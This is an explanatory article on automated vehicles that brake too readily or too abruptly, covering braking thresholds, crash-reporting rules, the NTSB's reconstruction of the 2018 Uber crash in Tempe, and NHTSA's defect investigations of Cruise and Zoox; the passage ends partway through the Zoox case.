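# Incidents caused by overcautious and abrupt braking in automated vehicles

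## How an automated vehicle decides to brake, and how its mistakes come to light

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a particular city or type of road. Robotaxis are the best-known example. Driver assistance can also steer and brake, but it relies on a human driver to watch the road throughout. Like human drivers, ADSs sometimes fail to brake when they should. They also sometimes brake hard for a danger that is not there, or stop in the road and stay there when a human driver would carry on. Drivers behind have run into vehicles that braked for no apparent reason, and stalled robotaxis have blocked junctions and delayed emergency crews.

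Engineers can make a vehicle brake less readily, but a vehicle that brakes for fewer doubtful dangers will sooner or later fail to brake for a real one. The balance between needless braking and missed dangers therefore depends heavily on how much bad behaviour the designers assume from other road users.

### From the sensors to the brakes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) divided an automated driving system (ADS) into three core elements: perception, decision and path planning, and execution or control. To see how these connect, suppose a robotaxi is travelling along a main road at 30 mph, about 13 metres per second, and a car is waiting at the mouth of a side road ahead.

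Detection begins when cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) pick up something solid at the roadside. Software groups the readings that seem to belong together into one object with a position and a size, and compares successive readings to estimate its speed, which in this case is zero. The software then classifies the object by assigning it to a category with some degree of confidence, here very probably a car and much less probably a rubbish container. The category matters because a car, unlike a container, may start to move.

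The system then predicts where the object could go over the next few seconds. For the waiting car, it might predict two paths, one in which the car stays put and one in which it pulls out, and assign a probability to each. The planner, the part of the ADS that sets the vehicle's path and speed, uses these predictions to choose whether to hold speed, ease off, move over within the lane or brake. If it chooses to brake, control software converts that decision into brake pressure. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the vehicle can slow a little at first and brake harder if the waiting car begins to roll.

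An automated vehicle has little time to decide whether to brake. At 30 mph, slowing at 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration due to gravity), it needs about 18 metres and almost three seconds to stop. It travels another 13 metres for each second it waits for better evidence. Early mistakes also affect later steps. If the software mistakes a drifting plastic bag for an animal, its prediction of how the object will move will be wrong too, and the planner may then brake in a way that would have been right for an animal.

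### False alarms and missed hazards

A false alarm occurs when the system reports a hazard that does not exist or does not need the response given. Shadows, steep driveways and metal signs on the outside of a bend can set off the automatic emergency brakes of ordinary cars. A missed hazard is a real one that the system fails to recognise or act on in time.

An automated vehicle can only estimate whether a hazard is real, so its software needs a probability threshold above which the vehicle brakes. Lowering the threshold makes the vehicle brake for more real hazards but also for more shadows, and raising it makes the vehicle brake for fewer of both.

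A calculation shows why a sensible designer would accept many false alarms. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, M the harm of not braking for a real one, and F the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is equivalent to p > F / (F + M). If hitting a pedestrian counts as 99 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the vehicle should brake once the probability exceeds 1 per cent. At that threshold, 99 in 100 cases will be false alarms.

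A needless stop does little harm on an empty road, however, and much more with a motorcyclist close behind. If the harm were ten times larger, the same calculation would put the threshold for braking at about 9 per cent. The calculation ignores, among other things, that a real planner can brake gently or steer, but it shows that the right amount of caution depends partly on who is following.

Better sensors or software can reduce both kinds of error at once. Without such improvements, engineers can reduce one only by increasing the other. For example, waiting for confirmation before braking filters out brief false alarms but delays the response to real hazards. Uber had built a one-second delay of this kind into the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

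### What the vehicle expects of other road users

A vehicle with perfect perception could still be overcautious. Even when the software correctly identifies a car in a side road, whether to brake depends on what that car's driver might do. The planner therefore needs an other-agent assumption, which is a rule about what other road users are able or likely to do.

Worst-case reachability, at one extreme, means planning for every position that another road user could physically reach. The waiting car could accelerate hard into the main road at any moment, so the robotaxi has to approach slowly enough to stop if it does. This prepares the vehicle for even the most reckless driver. It is also impractical, because almost everything on a road could physically do something dangerous. An oncoming car could swerve across the centre line within a second, and a vehicle that planned for this every time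 could hardly use a two-way street.

The other extreme is a reasonable-behaviour assumption, under which the vehicle plans only for conduct within stated bounds. The designers might assume that a driver who has to give way will creep forward but will not pull out directly in front of oncoming traffic. The robotaxi then passes at normal speed, as most people would, but risks a collision with the occasional driver who does not look. Most of the practical debate is about where to set the bounds, which formal models turn into minimum safe distances.

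### Hard braking, hesitation and stopping for good

People use the word "overcautious" for three kinds of behaviour that have different causes and do different kinds of harm.

Hard braking is deceleration well above that of ordinary driving. The danger is being hit from behind, especially when the braking builds up abruptly and gives the following driver little warning. There is no agreed threshold for hard braking, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits that automated vehicles need in the state, adopted one in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a braking event counts if the vehicle loses at least 3 metres per second of speed and slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit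 of 35 mph or more.

Hesitation is milder than abrupt braking. The vehicle keeps waiting for a larger gap in traffic, or edges into a junction and stops again. This delays and frustrates other drivers but seldom causes a collision.

An automated vehicle is immobilised when it stops in the road and does not resume without help. The stop is often deliberate. An automated driving system (ADS) that cannot continue a trip, because a sensor has failed or the situation is beyond it, has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the vehicle should stop, so a vehicle stopped in the middle of a junction can meet it, even if the risk to everyone else has increased.

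Remote assistants usually get a stopped vehicle moving again. They can supply information, suggest a path or give the vehicle a revised goal, such as going round an obstruction, but the ADS still does the driving. The California rules distinguish them from remote drivers, who brake and steer in real time. Leaving the driving to the ADS avoids steering a car over a mobile connection with a delay. However, the vehicle may stand in traffic until an assistant is free to respond, or longer if the response does not solve the problem.

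### Where the evidence comes from

The operating company has the most complete record of any incident. Its logs can show what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and when the brakes came on. Companies choose which of these records to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the selection.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, can obtain such logs. Its reports reconstruct a crash in more detail than any other public source. However, the board investigates few road crashes, and mostly serious ones, so readers can learn from its reports how a failure happened but very little about how often such failures occur.

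Researchers get their figures from the crash reports that named companies have had to file with NHTSA since 2021 under the Standing General Order (SGO), which covers certain crashes. The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply to crashes on public roads in which the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

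| What happened | When the company must report |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing | Within five calendar days of learning of it |
| None of these, but damage probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month |
| None of these, damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the following month |
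| None of these, damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report |
| Hard braking or a stall without any impact | No report |

The order counts a vehicle as involved in a crash if it contributed to someone else's collision by braking, or if anyone alleges that it did. A company would therefore have to report a crash in which its robotaxi braked and the car behind swerved into a third vehicle, if the injuries or damage were serious enough.

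The gap in the fourth row of the table matters here because a light bump from behind is a typical result of overcautious braking. Before June 2025 there was no damage minimum for reporting. AAMVA (2026), the association of motor vehicle administrators, warned in draft comments that low-damage crashes in which another vehicle strikes the automated one may now go unreported. The draft overstates the change by assuming that a crash must meet both the $1,000 test and the condition on who struck whom, when the order requires only one of them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, made the opposite complaint, that even a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 when a vehicle carries modern sensors. If so, many minor rear-end collisions are still reported to NHTSA. Nobody can measure from the SGO data how many go unreported, and counts from before and after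 the change are not comparable.

NHTSA considered these comments and left the order unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency explained that it had designed the limits to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. It acknowledged that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, but judged that minor bumps seldom give the agency information it can act on. It also declined to collect data on near-misses or mileage because it considers the order an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies.

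The data lack context needed for comparisons. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, warns that companies do not submit their fleet size or the distance driven, so a high count may only reflect a large fleet. One crash can produce several reports, and the first may rest on unverified information. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, in which case readers may lose the part of the report best suited to explaining why a vehicle braked.

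SGO reports can lead to a defect investigation. NHTSA normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, collecting reports and questioning the manufacturer, and may follow it with a deeper engineering analysis. A few crashes can be enough to start an evaluation. NHTSA opened one covering an estimated 500 Zoox vehicles after two reports, each of a motorcyclist hitting a Zoox vehicle that had braked suddenly (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2024).

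If the company or the agency concludes that there is a safety defect, the company must recall the vehicles, which for an ADS usually means installing new software. A recall can follow quickly. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency opened that case on 6 May 2026 after 16 crashes, and Avride filed a recall of 223 vehicles on 20 August. Avride's vehicles were not cautious enough, and could change lanes without leaving others enough room. Regulators may keep investigating after a software change. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that federal regulators were investigating whether a Waymo fix had worked, because reports of its robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses had continued.

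Incidents without a crash leave less evidence, but some appear in the logs of city agencies and emergency services. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority cited a series of 911 calls about vehicles that had blocked traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. According to the California State Assembly paper, the authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because few people are on the streets late at night to notice a stalled car and many would not think to call 911 about one. Such logs can show where a vehicle stood and what it blocked, but not what its software had detected.

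The same paper notes that the DMV knew of immobilisations only from social media and the news. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies will have to report immobilisations, hard braking, system failures and miles travelled, with some provisions taking effect in stages. Immobilisation reports must state how long the vehicle stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Braking reports must name the type of object the system perceived, which could give outsiders some evidence about false alarms.

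However, the braking reports are required only for vehicles on testing permits, not for a commercial service such as Waymo's. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* narrows this gap slightly by requiring first-time applicants for a commercial permit to submit their braking events from the previous 12 months.

A stall without a crash may still not appear in any crash database, and the new reports will not cover every stall. California counts a stop as an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then moves off on a remote assistant's advice falls outside both that definition and the SGO.

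## Accident investigation: the suppressed emergency braking in the 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's ADS was controlling the vehicle, and an Uber employee, known as the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the ADS failed. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the vehicle never braked for her, partly because of a rule Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres.

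In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed the crash from Uber's logs in enough detail to separate the effect of the rule suppressing emergency braking from the other failures.

### The last six seconds

The SUV was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the 45 mph limit. Herzberg was walking from the central median, on the SUV's left, towards its right. She crossed the space where two left-turn lanes begin, then the left through lane, and entered the SUV's lane. The ADS logged the following:

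| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the left lane and nowhere, alternating |
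| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly in its path |

The changes of classification were a bigger problem than the wrong labels themselves. Software normally predicts an object's path from its earlier positions, but Uber's software discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. Each time this happened, it treated Herzberg as a newly detected object with no known direction of travel.

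Without a history of positions, the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software could use the few new positions together with a typical goal for that kind of object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. As Herzberg walked across the road, the prediction therefore switched between an object standing still and one travelling alongside the SUV. The SUV would not hit the object in either case, so the planner had no reason to slow down.

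At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the SUV's lane, and the planner prepared to steer around her to the right. She was also walking to the right, so this would have worked only if she had stood still. By 1.2 seconds, the SUV could no longer steer around her, and the system detected an emergency for the first time.

The table shows the SUV slowing over the last few seconds. The ADS had begun to slow for a right turn on its route at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

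### A pedestrian outside the software's assumptions

Even if the software had correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned a goal to pedestrians near a crosswalk but not to pedestrians elsewhere. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a partial exception. If the software kept identifying someone as a pedestrian, it could predict a path from that person's observed movement, including a path across the road. The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the exception did not apply.

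The system assumed that other road users would behave within narrow limits, which roughly matched the law. Arizona requires people who cross outside a crosswalk to give way to vehicles, and signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross there. The NTSB found that Herzberg had broken state law by crossing where she did. It also concluded that methamphetamine might have impaired her perception and judgement.

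There was plenty of evidence that people crossed roads like this one. An X-shaped decorative brick path on the median looked like a walkway, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. In a one-day count on that stretch in June 2018, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, although a nearby music event had probably raised the numbers. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from junctions, and the company had trained them for it, although its software was poorly equipped to predict such crossings.

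The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated such crossings and had not adequately managed the risk. To meet that standard, a vehicle must plan for illegal behaviour that its operators see regularly, but not for every physically possible movement.

### The rules for emergency braking

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision would require deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration or deceleration changes, so a low limit on it means that the brakes have to come on gradually. At 5 metres per second cubed, a vehicle takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

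Once the system detected an emergency, it followed these steps:

1. It held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system gave the operator no alert when the second began.
2. If the situation was still hazardous after the second, and braking within the two limits could prevent the collision, the vehicle braked as hard as the limits allowed.
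3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. It did not brake as hard as it could merely to make the impact less severe.

The second step could seldom have helped with a real hazard. It used the same limits that defined the emergency, so the system had already calculated that braking within them would not prevent the collision. A second later, the vehicle would normally be much closer. Braking could have become sufficient only if, for instance, a pedestrian had moved on or the original reading had been wrong. If the danger was real and unchanged, the design left the response to the operator.

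In Tempe, the system began suppressing emergency braking 1.2 seconds before impact and stopped 0.2 seconds before impact. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the logs do not show whether the slowdown started before the operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published about two months after the crash, gives some different figures. It puts the threshold for emergency braking at 6.5 metres per second squared and states that the system detected the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. It also states that the system was not designed to alert the operator, whereas the board's final account includes the alert at the end of suppression.

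### Why Uber held back the brakes

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms from the ADS, which was still in development, might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It had earlier given the NTSB a similar reason, saying it wanted to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Software that kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a car, a bicycle and something unknown must have produced many doubtful readings, and a hard stop at 45 mph for one of them could have caused a crash behind. Unexpected hard braking later led to recalls of robotaxis. But the concern justifies the one-second delay much better than the lack of hard braking afterwards, because a hazard that is still there after a second is less likely to be a false alarm than one that has just appeared. Even after the delay,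 Uber's system braked more gently when a collision was unavoidable than when it could still prevent one.

The fleet's crash record shows why a developer might have worried about traffic behind. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the one in Tempe, in which its test vehicles were driving themselves. According to the NTSB, another vehicle struck the Uber vehicle in 33 of them:

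- 25 were rear-end collisions.
- In 8, the other vehicle sideswiped the Uber vehicle.

In one other crash, the Uber vehicle hit a bent post sticking out from a bicycle lane, and in another it hit a parked car after the operator swerved away from oncoming traffic. In the remaining two incidents, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary Uber vehicle.

The NTSB did not attribute the 25 rear-end collisions to hard braking. Drivers also run into cars that are waiting at a red light or slowing normally. Linking the collisions to false alarms would require knowing how hard each Uber vehicle was braking and why. Determining whether action suppression made such collisions rarer would also require knowing when Uber introduced it and how far the vehicles drove before and after that date.

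Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, whom Fortune (2018) described as the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations, emailed senior colleagues about the fleet's safety. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, Miller complained that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and wrote, "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles." He blamed poor behaviour by the operators or the technology. His complaint is hard to reconcile with a list of 37 events over a year and a half, in only two of which the Uber vehicle struck something. The list covers only vehicles that were driving themselves, so Miller may also have been counting damage under manual control. Neither source is enough to calculate a rate of false hard braking.

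### Why Volvo's emergency brakes were off

The XC90 came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, part of a package that Volvo calls City Safety. The system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's ADS took over.

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's emergency braking, and false alarms were not among them. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake controller also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems signaled it to brake. These were real engineering problems, but with Volvo's emergency braking off, only the operator could compensate for the limits in Uber's own design.

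### What braking from 1.2 seconds could have achieved

An approximate calculation by the author, not the NTSB, suggests that the other limits mattered just as much as Uber's one-second delay, so Herzberg might have died even without the delay.

When the system recognised the emergency, the SUV was doing about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, and had about 22 metres left. Suppose the brakes had immediately produced the full 7 metres per second squared that Uber allowed. The speed at impact, v, follows from the starting speed, the deceleration and the distance:

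v² = 19.2² − (2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 61

The SUV would have hit her at about 7.8 metres per second (between 17 and 18 mph), less than half the actual speed.

But Uber's jerk limit meant that braking force had to build up gradually. At the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the SUV would have reached Herzberg before it was braking fully. Repeating the calculation with this build-up gives the following results.

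| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened (no emergency braking) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the original jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 to 18 mph |

The estimates ignore the short delay before real brakes respond. They also assume the SUV was travelling at a steady speed before braking, although it was already slowing gently for its turn. Accounting for this slowing lowers the 35 mph in the second row to about 31 mph. With either figure, removing action suppression alone would have helped little, and the SUV would still have hit the pedestrian at a dangerous speed.

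Letting the vehicle brake when it could only soften the crash would have achieved even less if Uber had kept the one-second delay. Only 0.2 seconds and less than 4 metres remained before impact when suppression ended. With the original jerk limit, braking then would have slowed the vehicle by well under 1 mph. Uber would have had to change all three rules to reduce the impact substantially.

The SUV could have braked harder on that road than its software allowed. Tempe police found that it could slow there at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate it needed between 20 and 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, slightly less than the distance left. Because it would have travelled another 2 metres for every tenth of a second the brakes took to respond, it would probably still have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed. The collision was unavoidable at 1.2 seconds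 mainly in the sense that Uber's limits ruled out the braking needed to avoid it.

Under those limits, the vehicle would have had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact to stop in time. At that point, the software still classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Better prediction would therefore have prevented the crash without any change to the braking rules.

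### How Volvo's system would have responded

Volvo simulated what its standard system would have done if it had been switched on. Its engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to produce 20 versions of her movement broadly consistent with the video. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. The NTSB reported that, with no response from the driver, the SUV avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. A car can often avoid a pedestrian without stopping completely, because slowing down gives the pedestrian time to walk clear.

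Volvo's system started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system detected the emergency. Volvo's system did far better mainly because it braked promptly and hard, while Uber's waited and then barely braked.

There are reasons to treat the simulation with caution. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The results are also better than the system's stated limits suggest. City Safety was designed to handle pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and to slow the car by at most 28 mph, but an impact at less than 10 mph would have required it to slow the car by more than 33 mph.

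Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using a standard 2017 XC90 travelling at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, though the NTSB did not separate the two outcomes in its summary. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates the safety of new cars, had tested another 2017 Volvo with the same generation of equipment and found that it avoided an adult pedestrian crossing in front of it at speeds up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the SUV in Tempe.

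These tests show that Volvo's system could probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. But they all concern a case where there was a pedestrian to brake for, so they don't show how often the system would have braked unnecessarily over thousands of miles while running alongside Uber's software.

### The operator and the NTSB's findings

Uber's braking rules depended on the operator watching the road, but the operator that night was streaming a television show on a phone. While the SUV was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it.

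An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The SUV was coming out of a curve when its sensors first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve do not usually look that far outside their lane. Allowing for this, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. The street lighting was good enough, and nothing blocked the view.

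This undermines the idea that action suppression gave the operator a chance to step in. An attentive operator would have had reason to act well before the system recognised an emergency, while a distracted one got no alert when suppression began. The operator in Tempe happened to look up at about that moment, but almost all of the one-second suppression period passed before she turned the wheel.

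Uber also had good reason to know that some operators were not watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it checked camera recordings, identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, and dismissed nine of them. In the autumn of 2017 it nevertheless went from two people in each vehicle to one. It said that a new tablet had made it easier to log unusual events, and that using one operator let it run more vehicles. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and the NTSB noted that they get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable.

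The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to counter their complacency, all of which the board traced to an inadequate safety culture. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

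That statement does not mention action suppression by name, and the NTSB did not condemn the practice outright. It accepted that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since a system in development will raise false alarms and miss hazards. It objected to Uber's combination of delaying the braking, designing the system not to brake merely to reduce the severity of a crash, and switching off Volvo's system without replacing all its functions. The board found that not braking for an unavoidable crash and disabling Volvo's system had each increased the risk of testing on public roads.

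This seems a fair judgement. A developer can defend a delay if something else will respond to real emergencies during the delay. Uber relied on one person for that and rarely checked whether that person was paying attention. The board did not suggest how long a delay might be acceptable or how many false alarms would justify one, and none of its recommendations set a rule for how an ADS should brake. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system, and that regulators require and assess safety plans from companies testing automated vehicles.

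### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. An internal review's recommendations included an independent system that would brake automatically when a common type of collision was imminent, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Testing resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each vehicle and a top speed of 25 mph.

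By then Uber had shortened the period of action suppression in stages, testing the effects as it went, and then removed it. The vehicle would now brake in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact, and Uber had raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

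After the crash, Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on while the ADS was driving. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies had agreed how the vehicle would choose between conflicting brake commands. They had solved the problems that had justified switching the system off within nine months.

At the investigators' request, Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The company reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross the SUV's path. According to the company, the software began to brake more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her. By the author's estimate, the SUV could have stopped within that distance by braking at roughly 2.6 metres per second squared, an ordinary rate far below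 the level at which the old rules would have applied.

The result fits the other evidence that late recognition was the underlying problem. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had six months to study. Success in that one case is weak evidence of how the new software would handle an unfamiliar one.

The changes could have brought back the false alarms that Uber had feared. When investigators asked, Uber replied that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased. If so, the company had made its vehicles much readier to brake with no apparent drawback. Better tracking, which should reduce false alarms, could explain this.

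However, the NTSB attributed this claim to Uber and published no counts to support it. The claim also applied only to speeds up to 25 mph. A vehicle braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph. At the lower speed, the software can therefore wait until an uncertain object is much closer before deciding whether to brake hard, and it has more time to rule out a false alarm. Uber's answer did not establish whether its vehicles could have returned to 45 mph without either action suppression or more needless stops.

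## Defect investigations: rear-end collisions after unexpected hard braking

Uber had restricted emergency braking in its test vehicles because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. In the years after the Tempe crash, NHTSA investigated two robotaxi companies whose vehicles had braked hard without good reason and been hit from behind. General Motors' Cruise filed a recall in 2024, and Amazon's Zoox did so in 2025. NHTSA also investigated false braking in Tesla cars for more than four years and closed the case without a recall.

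### Cruise: braking for the road user behind

NHTSA opened the Cruise investigation on 12 December 2022, when it estimated the fleet at 242 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the summary its Office of Defects Investigation publishes when it opens a case, the concern about braking came from three crashes. In each crash, the ADS braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, who then hit the back of the vehicle. The crashes injured two people. All three vehicles had a safety driver on board. NHTSA also investigated, as a separate problem, Cruise vehicles that stopped in the road and stayed there.

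When a vehicle brakes because of a road user behind it, its software may have predicted that the road user would overtake and cut in. If the software predicts that a cyclist will swerve across the vehicle's path, it will slow the vehicle to leave room. If the cyclist stays behind, slowing down makes a collision more likely.

In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the company gave three possible causes of the unexpected braking:

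- The software wrongly predicted the immediate path of a road user close behind.
- The sensors became less precise because that road user was so close.
- The software reacted wrongly to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind.

The last of these is an ordinary false alarm that became dangerous because someone was following closely. A vehicle can make a wrong prediction even when it has detected the cyclist correctly.

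NHTSA collected data from Cruise and five other operators. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), counted 7,632 hard-braking events commanded by the Cruise ADS. NHTSA included every event that passed certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so a necessary stop for a child in the road would count. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* called these events "reports of hard braking", which could be misread as thousands of complaints. NHTSA published neither the thresholds nor the distance driven, so the total can't be used to calculate how often the vehicles braked hard per mile, or how often they did so unnecessarily.

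The agency concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these caused injuries, and all four involved vulnerable road users (a group including cyclists and motorcyclists). If all 10 crashes were among the 7,632 events, about one hard stop in 760 contributed to a crash. In most hard stops, there was probably nobody close behind, or the driver behind had left enough room.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), the fuller version of its filing, gives a slightly lower count of eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that "may be related" to the problem. Neither Cruise nor NHTSA explained the difference.

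### Cruise's objection

At a meeting in February 2024, Cruise gave NHTSA data that, according to Cruise's filing, showed a rate of unexpected braking "much lower than a human driver", along with evidence that software updates had greatly reduced such braking. In July, NHTSA asked Cruise to file a recall based on those updates so that the agency could close the case. Cruise did so in August. It described the recall as voluntary and said that it "does not agree with NHTSA's conclusion", but it did not say outright that a recall was unnecessary.

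The filing doesn't include the data on human drivers, name the datasets or define unexpected braking, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. Even if the comparison is correct, it doesn't account for how much warning the following driver gets. Human drivers often brake hard for a queue or a pedestrian that the driver behind can also see, but when a robotaxi brakes for something that isn't there, its brake lights may be the first warning. Cruise's vehicles could therefore have braked unexpectedly less often than human drivers do and still have caused more rear-end collisions per instance of unexpected braking.

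A better comparison would measure how often, per mile, Cruise vehicles and human drivers make unnecessary hard stops with someone close behind. NHTSA did not publish that comparison either. It had data from five of Cruise's competitors, but its closing summary does not show whether Cruise did better or worse than them.

The recall covered all 1,194 vehicles in Cruise's US fleet, but it applied only to software versions from before 14 May 2024, when the company restarted supervised driving. Cruise had paused operations in October 2023, after one of its robotaxis hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise had replaced the software before it filed the recall.

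### Zoox: two motorcyclists in five days

NHTSA opened its Zoox investigation on 10 May 2024 over two crashes. According to the agency's opening *ODI Resume* (2024), both crashes involved Toyota Highlanders that Zoox had fitted with its ADS, happened in daylight and caused minor injuries. Both vehicles had safety drivers on board.

According to the chronology Zoox filed with its recall, a motorcyclist in Las Vegas accelerated on 24 April, apparently to overtake a Highlander, just as the Highlander braked "unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist next to it. The motorcyclist hit the Highlander from behind.

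The second crash happened in San Francisco on 28 April. A Highlander had stopped at a red light and was bearing right after the light turned green. A motorcyclist lane-splitting, or riding between lines of traffic, came up quickly behind it and crossed from the left side of the lane to the right. The ADS wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. The safety driver then took over, but the motorcyclist hit the right rear corner of the vehicle and fell.

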